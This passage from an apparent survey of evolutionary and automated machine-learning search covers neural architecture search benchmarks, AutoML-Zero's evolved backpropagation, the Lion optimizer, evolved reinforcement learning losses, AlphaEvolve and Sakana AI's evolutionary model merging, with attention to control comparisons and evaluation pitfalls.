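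Such a narrow range also makes it hard to tell which architecture is best. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 architectures with a different seed, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average. The rankings from the two seeds had a Kendall's tau of 0.48, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), which means that about a quarter of all pairs swapped places. Changing the number of cells disturbed the ranking almost as much, with a tau of 0.54. This matters because DARTS and similar methods search with eight cells and then build the final network with 20.

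### Shared weights and scrambled rankings

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared several methods with random sampling, using ten seeds for each method. On PTB, ENAS averaged a perplexity of 59.9 and DARTS 60.6, against 60.1 for random architectures. NAO, which learns to predict how well an architecture will perform, was worse at 62.0. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat the random average accuracy of 96.4%, but by less than half a percentage point. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly outperformed random sampling, but their p-values for ENAS and NAO on CIFAR-10 were 0.01 or less, so those two methods seem to have a real but tiny advantage there.

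They traced much of the problem to weight sharing. To measure its effect, they used a search space of only 32 language-model cells and trained each cell separately ten times, which gave a reliable ranking. They then trained all 32 with shared weights and ranked them again. Over ten runs, the average tau between the two rankings was −0.004, so the shared-weight ranking was practically useless for identifying good cells. On a much larger space of image cells, the average was 0.195, which still means that about 40% of pairs were in the wrong order.

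A plausible reason is that each shared weight has to serve many candidates at once, so its value suits the mixture better than it suits any one of them. Yu and colleagues tested 12 cells and found that those sharing no weights ranked highest, and that cells ranked lower the more they shared. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) also found that rankings from shared weights were unreliable. They showed some relation to the true order but varied greatly between runs, and the top-ranked candidate's true rank was between 15th and 19th.

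When rankings are bad, the outer loop lacks useful fitness scores. When Yu and colleagues ran the same search algorithms using accuracies from separately trained networks, the average result rose from 91.8% to 93.5% for ENAS and from 92.6% to 93.1% for NAO. So the selection procedures could work when their fitness scores were informative.

Li and Talwalkar's good results with weight sharing are consistent with this, because they used the shared weights only to screen thousands of candidates and then retrained four finalists separately. A poor ranking also does little harm in the DARTS space, where almost every network is good.

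### A search space with every result known

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) built *NAS-Bench-101*, which makes it possible to compare search methods without these complications. They defined a space of small image-classification cells with at most seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation, which came to about 423,000 cells after they removed duplicates. They trained each cell on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of over five million networks and more than 100 years of TPU time. They published the results as a table, so other researchers can run a search by looking up accuracies instead of training networks.

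Since lookups take almost no computation, Ying and colleagues could run each method 500 times. Regularized evolution began to outperform random search after about 25 architectures. It reached random search's final result in about a fifth of the time and continued to improve. Two methods that use statistical models to choose candidates did equally well, while reinforcement learning improved much more slowly. In a separate comparison with 100 runs of each, evolution with aging beat evolution without it, and both beat random search.

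Evolution works here because similar cells have similar accuracy. Ying and colleagues took long random walks through the space, changing one operation or connection at a time, and found that the accuracies of cells remained correlated up to about six changes apart. A mutated copy of a good cell is therefore more likely to be good than a random cell. About 35% of the space lies within six changes of one of the top cells, so a search can often start near one by chance.

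The best cell averaged 94.32% test accuracy, only 1.2 percentage points more than a cell modeled on ResNet, a standard hand-designed network. More than half of all cells in the space exceeded 90%. The experiment is strong evidence that evolution finds the best cells faster than random search in this space, but most of the accuracy comes from the space itself.

### When good candidates are rare

How much selection can help depends on how rare good candidates are. Suppose a fraction p of the search space is good enough. Random search then needs 1/p draws on average to find a good candidate, and its chance of success within n draws is

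1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For small p, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p draws. The last column of the table uses four GPU-hours per candidate, the figure Li and Talwalkar give for full training on CIFAR-10.

| Fraction good enough | Average draws needed | Draws for a 95% chance | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 GPU-hours |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 59 | 3 GPU-days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 167 GPU-days |
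| 1 in 50,000 | 50,000 | About 150,000 | 23 GPU-years |

The DARTS space belongs in the first row if average quality is enough. The last row is roughly the chance that a random draw from NAS-Bench-101 is one of the 12 cells that are statistically hard to distinguish from the best. The longest searches by Ying and colleagues had time to evaluate around 5,000 candidates, so random search would have only about a one in ten chance of finding such a cell.

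In Yu and colleagues' experiments with accurate fitness scores, the best cell that NAO found in ten runs ranked 3,543rd out of 423,624. They calculate a 92% chance that this beats random search, but they allow random search only ten draws, one for each complete run of NAO. By the formula above, random search would need about 120 draws to match that rank on average, and the ten NAO runs together probably scored more candidates than that.

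Selection can need far fewer than the 1/p draws of random search if partly good candidates score better than bad ones. If a good architecture needs the right option in each of ten places, with four options per place, random search needs about a million draws (4¹⁰). But if each right option raises the score on its own, a search can settle one place at a time, with about four random tries for each, or about 40 in total. Without such partial credit, selection can't favor partly good candidates, as in Hinton and Nowlan's model without learning.

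Evidence from broader search spaces supports selection over random search. In the much freer space of the 2017 image classifiers, selection raised accuracy by about seven points. Most random programs in the Primer search could not train stably, and good programs are much rarer still in AutoML-Zero. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, states that random search can find any good architecture given enough computation but is less efficient than guided search.

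*Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) reports a smaller comparison, using networks that label every part of an image. Twenty designs from a trained search program scored reliably higher than 20 random ones, both after the short training used in the search and after longer training. The two training lengths also gave similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.73 for the searched designs and 0.90 for the random ones. Like the tests by Yang and colleagues, this comparison used random sampling as its control, so it shows that the search learned something but not that it was worth the resources it used.

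A narrow search space built from proven parts almost always yields a good network, but the search itself then adds little and cannot discover unfamiliar designs. Yang and colleagues called for more expressive spaces that contain bad networks as well as good ones.

### Whether searched designs transfer

A design that scores best in the search that found it may be no better than others elsewhere. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many published Transformer variants, including the Evolved Transformer, in one codebase. Their baseline had 223 million weights. They kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation about equal wherever they could, and used the same hyperparameters for nearly every variant. They pretrained each variant, fine-tuned it on three language tasks, and tested it separately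 on English-to-German translation.

Most variants brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did mainly were small changes (such as a different activation function), made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. Among the new architectures, a few that use only some of their weights at a time did well, as did two with a different form of attention. The rest, including the Evolved Transformer, generally performed poorly.

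This agrees with the original Evolved Transformer results, in which the gain shrank as the models grew. Fixed hyperparameters may also have disadvantaged unusual designs, because the settings came from earlier work on an ordinary Transformer. Errors in reimplementing the techniques are a less likely explanation, because Fedus and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

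Differences in size also make search results harder to transfer. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and found that the best one could change with scale. A search that scores small networks accurately may therefore still pick the wrong design for a large one.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the test with newer modifications and models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same data with the same recipe and measured average accuracy on 12 language tasks. To estimate noise, they trained the baseline with three seeds, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Only two of the 19 modifications significantly improved accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters after correction for multiple comparisons, and one of those two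 failed to train stably at 3 billion.

The list included the squared ReLU from Primer, one of the two changes behind most of that search's success. It scored 48.78%, compared with 48.29% for the baseline. This gap would be significant on its own, but its p-value after the correction was 0.35. The result doesn't settle whether the squared ReLU helped, because it got only one run and three seeds give only a rough estimate of the noise.

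The comparison was also harder than the one in Primer. Zhao and colleagues used a baseline with SwiGLU, a newer activation function that Fedus and colleagues had found to work better than plain ReLU. They also compared models after a fixed amount of training, while Primer's main advantage was that it needed less computation to reach a given quality. A small gain over SwiGLU would be a respectable result for an evolved change if runs with more random seeds confirmed it.

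### Language models that propose architectures

Recent searches often use a language model instead of random mutation to propose candidates. The model has learned from published papers and code, so its first suggestion is likely to be far better than a random draw, and beating random architectures would be little evidence that the search itself helps. A better control would ask the same model for the same number of independent proposals, without showing it earlier scores, and keep the best. Any gain over this control would come from the feedback between rounds.

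*PhaseNAS* (2025) switches between a smaller and a larger language model during the search, depending on how well its candidates perform. The paper mainly compares this method with an earlier one that also relies on a language model, using the same benchmark and search procedure. It reports that switching works substantially better than using either model alone. This result is evidence about how to use language models in a search, but it does not measure what selection adds to their proposals.

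*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. Language models first design a complete architecture, using at most 160 evaluations. The system then treats parts of that design as slots with a fixed list of options, and a conventional search tries up to 160 combinations. The paper reports the original design and the best searched design separately. It excludes the original from the searched designs because a search that found nothing better would otherwise return the original, and the failure would not show.

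This measures what the conventional search adds after the language models have finished. It doesn't isolate their unaided first proposal, since up to 160 evaluations may already have shaped the original design. To test whether the second stage needs anything better than random search, researchers could fill the same slots at random 160 times and keep the best result. The scores on NAS-Bench-360, one of the two benchmarks, come from a single run per task, so small differences between the two stages could be due to chance.

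## Evolving learning algorithms as programs

In architecture search, people choose how the networks learn, and the search covers only their structure. AutoML-Zero, from Real and colleagues, searches over both by evolving the whole learning program. Good programs are also much rarer than good architectures usually are, so finding them depends more on selection.

### Programs with three functions

A program works on a small memory of numbered scalars (single numbers), vectors and matrices. Each instruction reads from some addresses and writes its result to another, for example "multiply scalar 2 by vector 5 and store the result in vector 1". The 65 elementary operations range from addition and sines to matrix products and random numbers. Real and colleagues kept to mathematics that students typically learn before calculus. They left out derivatives, so a program that uses gradients has to calculate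 them from simpler operations.

The instructions belong to three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn. The system scores a program on one task as follows:

1. It sets the memory to zero and runs Setup once.
2. For each training example, it loads the features and runs Predict, which leaves a prediction at a fixed address. It then loads the correct answer and runs Learn.
3. For each validation example, it runs only Predict and compares the prediction with the answer.

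The memory persists from one example to the next, so Learn can store weights there for Predict to use, although the system doesn't reserve any addresses for weights.

The outer loop is aging evolution with three kinds of mutation. A mutation can insert or delete an instruction, replace all the instructions in one function with random ones, or change one argument of one instruction. Deletions are twice as likely as insertions, which keeps programs from growing needlessly.

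Many mutations have no effect, such as an instruction that writes to an address the program never reads. To avoid scoring the same algorithm again, the system runs each new program on ten training and ten validation examples and turns the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches one in its records, the system reuses the old score. This made the search four times faster. The duplicates still join the population, because two programs that behave identically now may behave differently after another mutation.

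### How rare working programs are

Real and colleagues used random search to measure how rare good programs are. Their easiest task type was linear regression, where the answer is a weighted sum of eight random features. They counted a program as acceptable if it beat a hand-designed linear model trained by gradient descent. About one random program in 10⁷ was acceptable. Evolution found acceptable programs five times as efficiently as random search.

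The researchers had improved even these odds by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the length of each function to match a known solution, with four instructions for Learn. Without such simplifications, random search would have found nothing. Slightly harder versions of the task added a constant to the answer or required the search to find the whole program instead of only Learn. Good programs for even a trivial task could be as rare as one in 10¹², and evolution's lead over random search grew as the tasks became harder. The comparison understates that lead because the researchers counted at most one success per evolutionary run.

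Evolution probably benefits from partial credit here, since a program that learns badly still predicts better than one that doesn't learn.

### One task or many

The central experiment used data that no linear model can fit. For each task, the researchers made a "teacher", a small neural network with random weights, and used its outputs as the correct answers:

y = u · max(0, Mx).

Here x holds eight features, M is a random 8 × 8 matrix and u is a random vector. Random search could no longer find any solutions.

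When the search used a single task, evolution found the teacher's formula and wrote the teacher's weights into the program as constants, so the program did not need to learn. When the search used many tasks, up to 100, each had a different teacher, so no fixed set of weights could do well on most of them. Evolution then produced a program that learned each teacher's weights by backpropagation.

The evolved program begins with random first-layer weights W, random second-layer weights w and a learning rate η. Predict calculates

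h = Wx, a = max(0, h), ŷ = w · a,

which is the teacher's formula with adjustable weights. Learn then does the following, where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

1. Set g to 1 for each hidden unit that was active (h at least zero) and to 0 for the others.
2. Calculate the error, e = y − ŷ.
3. Calculate d = ηeg.
4. Calculate b = d ∘ w, which spreads the error back over the hidden units.
5. Add bxᵀ to W.
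6. Add d to w.

Suppose x = (1, 2), W has rows (0.5, 0.75) and (−1, 0.25), w = (0.4, 0.3) and η = 0.1. The hidden values are h = (2, −0.5), so only the first unit is active and the prediction is 0.8. If the right answer is 1.8, the error is 1 and d is (0.1, 0). The first row of W becomes (0.54, 0.83) and w becomes (0.5, 0.3). The prediction for the same example is now 1.1, which is closer to 1.8.

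The update to W exactly matches gradient descent on half the squared error, but the update to w is only approximate. True gradient descent would add ηea to w, which depends on how strongly each unit was active, while the evolved update depends only on whether each unit was active. The two updates never point in opposite directions, because a is never negative. An exact version needs nine instructions, the number the search allowed for Learn, and the evolved version uses eight.

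Selection produced both the inner objective and the method of pursuing it, because nobody gave these programs a loss to minimize. Fitness was the error on validation examples, and the evolved code reduces the error on training examples. The experiment had plenty of training data from the same teacher, so the two objectives nearly coincide and have little opportunity to conflict.

The contrast between one task and many fits the earlier rule for when selection favours learning, because an inborn answer can handle every task when there is a single teacher but only about 1 in 100 when there are 100 teachers.

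It is less clear how much credit evolution deserves for inventing backpropagation. The search allowed only operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, three in Predict and eight in Learn, and it fixed the number of instructions. These restrictions still left about 5 × 10³⁷ ways to fill the two functions, but they excluded nearly every other kind of learner. The paper also describes only one experiment, in which a quarter of the worker processes scored programs on 100 tasks and the rest used 22, five or one. Workers in AutoML-Zero normally exchange programs, so programs that evolved on a few tasks may have been ancestors of the final one.

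### Evolving an image classifier from nothing

Another set of experiments dropped most of these restrictions. All programs started empty, functions could grow, and Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations. Each task was to tell apart two classes of pictures from CIFAR-10 or from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To save time, the researchers compressed each picture to between 8 and 256 numbers. They used 36 of the 45 possible pairs of classes for the search and kept the other nine for choosing among the results.

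In 13 of 20 runs, the best program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on the nine held-out pairs. Real and colleagues took the best program overall, tuned its constants for full-size pictures, and compared it with two standard models tuned with the same total computation. The table gives test accuracy for telling two classes apart, where guessing scores about 50%.

| Pictures | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
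|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The improvement on three datasets not used in the search is good evidence that the program is a general learner. However, both baselines are weak by modern standards, and the search space could not express convolutions, which most image classifiers use.

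The winning program multiplies pairs of features together, adds noise to its input and scales every gradient to the same length. It also predicts with the sum of all the weights it has had during training, which is equivalent to averaging them. Removing the summing lowered accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, more than removing any other component.

At the end of Predict, the program replaces its current weights with the sum, and at the start of Learn it restores the weights it replaced. The two functions alternate during training, so the replacement has no effect. During validation, Learn never runs, so the sum stays in place. The evolved program therefore uses different weights in training and validation, although none of its instructions identifies the phase.

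These results also needed several improvements to the search. In a smaller version with fewer operations, plain evolution never beat a two-layer network in 30 runs. About half the runs succeeded once the system exchanged programs between workers, detected duplicates, mixed MNIST tasks with CIFAR-10 tasks and stopped weak programs early. Without early stopping, 27% of runs succeeded when the search used both kinds of task, and none succeeded when it used MNIST alone. The final test used CIFAR-10.

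### Adapting an algorithm to its tasks

Real and colleagues then started the search from the evolved backpropagation program and varied the tasks, running each experiment and its control 30 times.

With only 80 training examples, eight of 30 runs evolved a noisy ReLU, which adds random numbers to the hidden units and so makes the examples harder to memorize. With 800 examples, none of the 30 runs did. This is a real difference, though most runs with 80 examples did not evolve it.

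All 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls during training when programs had only ten passes through the data, but only three did when programs had 100. One program lowers the rate by replacing it after every example with its arctangent, which is slightly smaller. From 0.37, the rate falls to about 0.04 after one pass through 800 examples and 0.014 after ten.

The last adaptation appeared on tasks with ten classes instead of two, where 24 of 30 runs evolved algorithms that calculated the learning rate from the average of the weights. None of the 30 control runs did this, and Real and colleagues say they do not know why the adaptation arose.

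### Expressions that fit only the search tasks

An evolved program can use a quantity such as the average weight as its learning rate just because that quantity happens to be a suitable size. Real and colleagues call this hyperparameter coupling. Some evolved programs used the length of a vector as the learning rate because it was close to the best rate on the search tasks. On new data with more features, the length changed and performance could drop sharply.

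If the vector holds standardized features, each typically about 1 in size, its norm is roughly the square root of the number of features. Going from 16 features to the 3,072 of a full CIFAR-10 image makes the norm about 14 times larger, and a learning rate 14 times too large can easily ruin training.

Such an expression gets the same fitness on the search tasks as a constant of the same value. To restore performance, the researchers had to read the code, find the line and replace it with a tunable constant, work they describe as time-consuming. The 84.06% on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from an evolved program that people had cleaned up and retuned.

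### Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used the same approach but took the network and its gradients as given and evolved only the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The population started as copies of AdamW, the usual optimizer for large models. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to m/√v.

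Mutations inserted, deleted or altered statements built from 45 mathematical functions. A random search through two million programs found nothing close to AdamW. Evolution did better partly because it had a better starting point, so tuning AdamW's constants is the more useful control. Evolution also beat this tuning, which had four times as much computation.

Each candidate trained a small model for at most 20 minutes on one chip. The optimizer was meant for models that could be over 10,000 times larger, and scores on the small proxy tasks did not reliably predict its performance on them. Chen and colleagues checked promising programs from two runs on a task about 500 times larger. Performance on this task began to fall after 15% of the search in one run and after 90% in the other, while fitness on the proxy task kept rising. Across 50 runs, those that began to overfit late tended to find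 better optimizers. The researchers therefore chose the winner through a second round of selection, in which they tested candidates on progressively larger tasks.

The winning program still needed simplification. Software removed statements that had no effect, which made up about 70% of the code by the end of a search. People then removed an arcsine and a clipping step that made no difference to quality. They also recognized that dividing m by √(m²) leaves only its sign, +1 or −1. The result is Lion. With gradient g, learning rate η and weight decay λ, which slightly shrinks the weights, it updates each weight w as follows:

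u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.

The 0.99 comes from combining two evolved averaging steps. Chen and colleagues round the steps' constants to 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99. The unrounded constants, 0.899 and 1.109, multiply to 0.997, which gives the evolved program a memory of over 300 steps, compared with about 100 for the published default.

Lion stores one running average per weight instead of two, which saves memory. Earlier optimizers had also used the sign of the gradient, so Lion's main novelty is that it computes one average for the current step and a different one to store. A small vision Transformer reached 79.46% accuracy on ImageNet when trained with Lion and 78.89% with AdamW. Versions of Lion that used the same average for both purposes reached about 78.2%. Google adopted Lion for a model that predicts clicks on search ads.

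Its results on language models were weaker from the start. On two small text datasets, it trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW did. On a large, high-quality dataset, with models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, it matched the baseline's perplexity throughout training but scored slightly better on later language tests.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested Lion among 11 optimizers for language models, tuning each separately. Lion performed about as well as AdamW, at most 5% slower, and fell further behind as models grew. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, and correcting the learning rate in one popular AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Many of the speedups claimed for new optimizers may therefore come from poorly tuned baselines.

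The fastest optimizers in that comparison, such as Muon, were designed by hand and multiply gradients by matrices instead of treating each weight separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models below 520 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a modified Muon sustains a speedup of 20% to 30% at that size. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their search space was biased towards familiar optimizers and lacked the functions for advanced second-order methods, so a longer search might not have found anything similar to Muon and the other matrix-based optimizers.

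According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the sudden jump between −1 and +1 in Lion's sign step can prevent some models from converging, and a hand-designed successor replaces the step with a smooth arctangent. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) presents another evolved optimizer that uses signs and calls this convergent evidence that signs work. But that search scored candidates on runs of 500 steps, and the winner has not yet been shown to work in longer training.

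### Evolved losses for reinforcement learning

Evolution can also be used to search for the loss function, leaving gradient descent unchanged. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), each candidate is a small graph of operations. The graph's inputs include the agent's state, action, reward and next state, and its output is the loss the agent minimizes, as *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020) explains.

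The starting point for comparison is Q-learning, in which a network Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s. The estimate should equal the immediate reward r plus the discounted estimate for the next state, γQ′, where Q′ comes from an older copy of the network. The usual loss is the square of the discrepancy:

δ = Q(s, a) − (r + γQ′).

The best evolved losses had the form δ² + kQ(s, a), with k around 0.1 or 0.2. The winner, DQNReg, scored 3.907 in the search, compared with 2.28 for δ² alone, which ranked 13,246th. Two of ten runs found DQNReg, and the other leading runs found losses that were harder to interpret.

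The added term penalizes high estimates. If the target r + γQ′ stays fixed, the loss is lowest when 2δ + k = 0, so Q settles k/2 below the target. This probably helps because Q-learning tends to overestimate. It usually takes the highest of several noisy estimates for the next state, which is often too high by chance. The evolved inner objective is therefore a biased measure of reward, but agents trained on it perform better.

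Some of the evolved losses also contained standalone terms such as r and γQ′. These do not depend on the weights being trained, so they have no effect on gradient descent, and selection did not remove them.

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) searches for learning rules only within a mathematical family whose members are all guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy, whereas most random programs in AutoML-Zero learn nothing.

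DiscoRL, a more recent system from Google DeepMind, also discovers a reinforcement learning rule, but its outer loop uses gradients instead of evolution. Like MAML, it backpropagates through the inner loop's learning updates, an approach that *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* calls meta-gradient reinforcement learning. DeepMind needed extra techniques to make the calculation practical. DiscoRL learned the rule from 57 Atari games, and DeepMind reports that the rule matches or beats the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks.

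DiscoRL shows that discovering a learning algorithm does not require mutation and selection. It is harder to say whether gradients or evolution work better for this, because few studies compare them directly. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons before its own.

### Language models that write the mutations

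Since 2023, a growing number of program searches have replaced random edits with edits by a language model. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system gives a language model some of the better programs in the population, prompts it for improved versions and scores the results automatically. Selection works much as before, but the language model can base its edits on the existing code, target likely faults and change many lines at once.

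As in architecture search, it is hard to tell what selection adds, because the model has knowledge of published work and could recall backpropagation instead of discovering it. Results also depend on how people set up the search. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) finds that prompt design heavily influences the new programs, and *AdaEvolve* (2026) notes that developers still tune population sizes and mutation rates by hand for each problem.

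Most of these searches produce mathematical constructions or ordinary software. One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results does involve a gradient-based inner loop. The goal was to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, which is equivalent to writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers, T, as a sum of as few simple pieces as possible. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, the initial program can be an ordinary one that uses Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, to minimize

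‖T − Σ u ⊗ v ⊗ w‖²,

where each u ⊗ v ⊗ w is one piece. The language model then revises the program, including its optimizer, the extra terms in its loss, the starting values and the rules for restarting.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice. The evolved program is an optimizer, but it solves one kind of mathematical problem and does not have to predict anything about new examples. The search is closer to AutoML-Zero's single-task experiment than to the one with 100 teachers, since one good answer is enough and the search does not have to produce a general learner.

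## Evolving merges of language models

Evolutionary model merging is a way to search for good combinations of models that are already trained. Hobbyists and researchers had been merging models by trial and error, and by early 2024 merged models made up much of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI replaced this trial and error with an evolutionary search.

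### Why averaged weights can work

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a useless one. The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, so a network with m hidden layers of n units each has (n!)ᵐ equivalent versions. The tenth unit in one network therefore usually doesn't match the tenth in another, and averaging mixes unrelated features.

Models fine-tuned from one base avoid this problem, because they start with the same units in the same places and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound on the damage. If K limits how sharply the loss curves, the averaged model's loss exceeds the average loss of the two models by at most

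(K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

Doubling the distance between the models quadruples this bound, which helps explain why merging tends to fail after long, divergent fine-tuning.

Most merging methods work with task vectors. If θ₀ is the base model and θₖ is the model fine-tuned on task k, the task vector and the merged model are

τₖ = θₖ − θ₀,

θ_new = θ₀ + Σₖ λₖτₖ.

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) relates task vectors to gradients. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the task vector τₖ is exactly −η∇Lₖ(θ₀), so adding task vectors has the same effect as one step on all the tasks together. With longer fine-tuning, this equivalence is only approximate.

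Task vectors can also conflict, when one task raises a weight and another lowers it. TIES handles this in three steps:

1. Keep the largest entries of each task vector and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and note the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries with that sign.

If three models change a weight by 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, the total is positive, so TIES discards the −0.4 and averages the other two, changing the weight by 0.4. A plain average of all three would change it by about 0.13.

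DARE thins out the task vectors at random. It draws a mask mₖ whose entries are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and calculates

τ̂ₖ = (1 − mₖ) ∘ τₖ / (1 − p).

When p is 0.9, DARE keeps about one entry in ten and multiplies it by ten, so the expected change to each weight stays the same while fewer entries from different models overlap. DARE-TIES then merges the resulting sparse vectors with TIES.

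### Searching over recipes

Akiba and colleagues used DARE-TIES with two numbers for each source model, its weight λ and its density (the share of its task vector that is kept). With three source models, the genotype had six numbers. They also tried more detailed recipes that treated groups of layers separately, but saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to limited data.

They searched with CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over recipes and repeats four steps:

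1. Draw a batch of recipes from the distribution.
2. Build the merged models and score them.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the best recipes.
4. Stretch the distribution in directions that have recently brought improvement and narrow it in others.

The covariance matrix stores the shape of the distribution, including which numbers tend to improve fitness when they change together. Each number started at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/6. Akiba and colleagues' formula gives a batch size of nine for six numbers, so their 1,000 trials amount to about 111 rounds. They kept the recipe with the highest fitness, though its score was probably due in part to luck.

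A second search kept the weights fixed and evolved the path that data takes through the layers of two models. With two 32-layer models, choosing any of the 64 layers, or none, at each of 60 steps would allow about 10¹⁰⁹ paths. Akiba and colleagues instead listed all the layers of one model followed by all those of the other, repeated the list three times, and gave each of the 192 positions an on-off switch, which reduced the number of paths to about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

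A layer may work badly on input from an unfamiliar layer, so the search also evolved factors that rescale the data between layers. Setting all these factors to 1 in one finished merge lowered its performance by more than 20%. Each of the 100 generations had 128 candidates. The resulting model had 10 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

The two searches can be run in sequence. Akiba and colleagues first merged weights, then searched for a path through the layers of the merged model and one of its source models.

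### The Japanese maths experiment

The experiment merged a Japanese model, Shisa Gamma, with two English maths models, WizardMath and Abel, to try to make a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. All three were fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. The final test had 250 school-level word problems. An answer counted as correct only if its last number was right and its reasoning was in Japanese. The table also gives the average score on nine tests of general Japanese ability.

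| Model | Japanese maths | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Evolved weights | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Evolved path | 36.4% | 53.2 |
| Evolved weights, then path | 55.2% | 66.2 |
| TIES, untuned | 4.4% | 63.7 |
| DARE-TIES, untuned | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Stacked layers, untuned | 0.0% | 16.1 |
| Best fine-tuning (WizardMath) | 43.2% | 55.9 |

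The maths scores are based on 250 problems, so each has a standard error of about three percentage points. The evolved weights solved 42 more problems than untuned DARE-TIES, far too many to attribute to chance. The path search added only eight, so its benefit is uncertain.

This is good evidence that tuning the recipe matters, but weaker evidence that tuning it requires evolution. The untuned merge used a single recipe with settings from a popular tutorial, and the comparison did not include random search. With only six numbers to set, 1,000 random recipes might have done nearly as well. According to Song and Zheng, Bayesian optimization produces competitive merges with fewer evaluations. It fits a statistical model to past scores and uses that model to choose the next recipe.

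Some of the improvement also comes from answering in the right language. WizardMath scores 83.2% on similar problems in English, so its 18.4% here greatly understates its mathematical ability. Akiba and colleagues examined a merge of larger models and found that it fixed cases where the maths model had reasoned correctly but in English, as well as cases where it had misunderstood the Japanese or reasoned incorrectly. Scoring answers regardless of language would show how much each kind of correction contributed.

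In the fine-tuning comparison, each source model was trained on the same 1,069 problems that the evolutionary search used for fitness. The training runs used three learning rates and updated either all the weights or a small set of added ones (LoRA). Each fine-tuned model started from one source model, while the merge combined three. Fine-tuning the merged model would have shown whether combining the two methods gave further gains.

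The higher general Japanese score is more surprising, because fitness measured only maths. Part of the 4.4-point gain comes from a maths test among the nine general tests. Without it, the average rises by 2.5 points, from 70.6 for Shisa Gamma to 73.1 for the evolved weights. Most of the remaining gain comes from two question-answering tests. On a test of logical inference between sentences, the score fell from 72.1 to 65.7.

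The maths result also held with other source models. WizardMath's licence forbids commercial use, and Akiba and colleagues released the merge under a similar restriction. They then repeated the search with a freely licensed maths model instead of WizardMath, and that merge scored 52.4%. With two 13-billion-parameter models that scored 13.2% and 8.0% on their own, a merge with evolved weights scored 31.2%, and adding a path search raised this to 34.0%.

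They also tested the effect of including irrelevant models, such as ones for French or biomedicine. This required a slight change to the method, which scored 50.0% without any irrelevant models. Adding one or two lowered the score to 46.8%, four to 48.4% and eight to 40.8%. A perfect search could give every irrelevant model a weight of zero and lose nothing, so the drop reflects the difficulty of searching over 22 numbers instead of six.

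### Fitness questions the models had already seen

The maths problems come from GSM8K, a popular benchmark with separate training and test questions. Akiba and colleagues tried measuring fitness on the training set, translated into Japanese, but this did not work well because open maths models had already trained on those questions. A merge could score well by recalling solutions, so selection would favour recipes that preserved the recall, even if they did not help with new problems.

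They therefore took their fitness data from the test set. The final evaluation used the test set's first 250 questions, which already existed in Japanese, and the search used translations of the other 1,069. The two sets had no questions in common, and a recipe of six numbers has little capacity to memorize answers. The final evaluation was therefore reasonably free of contamination from the evolved weights.

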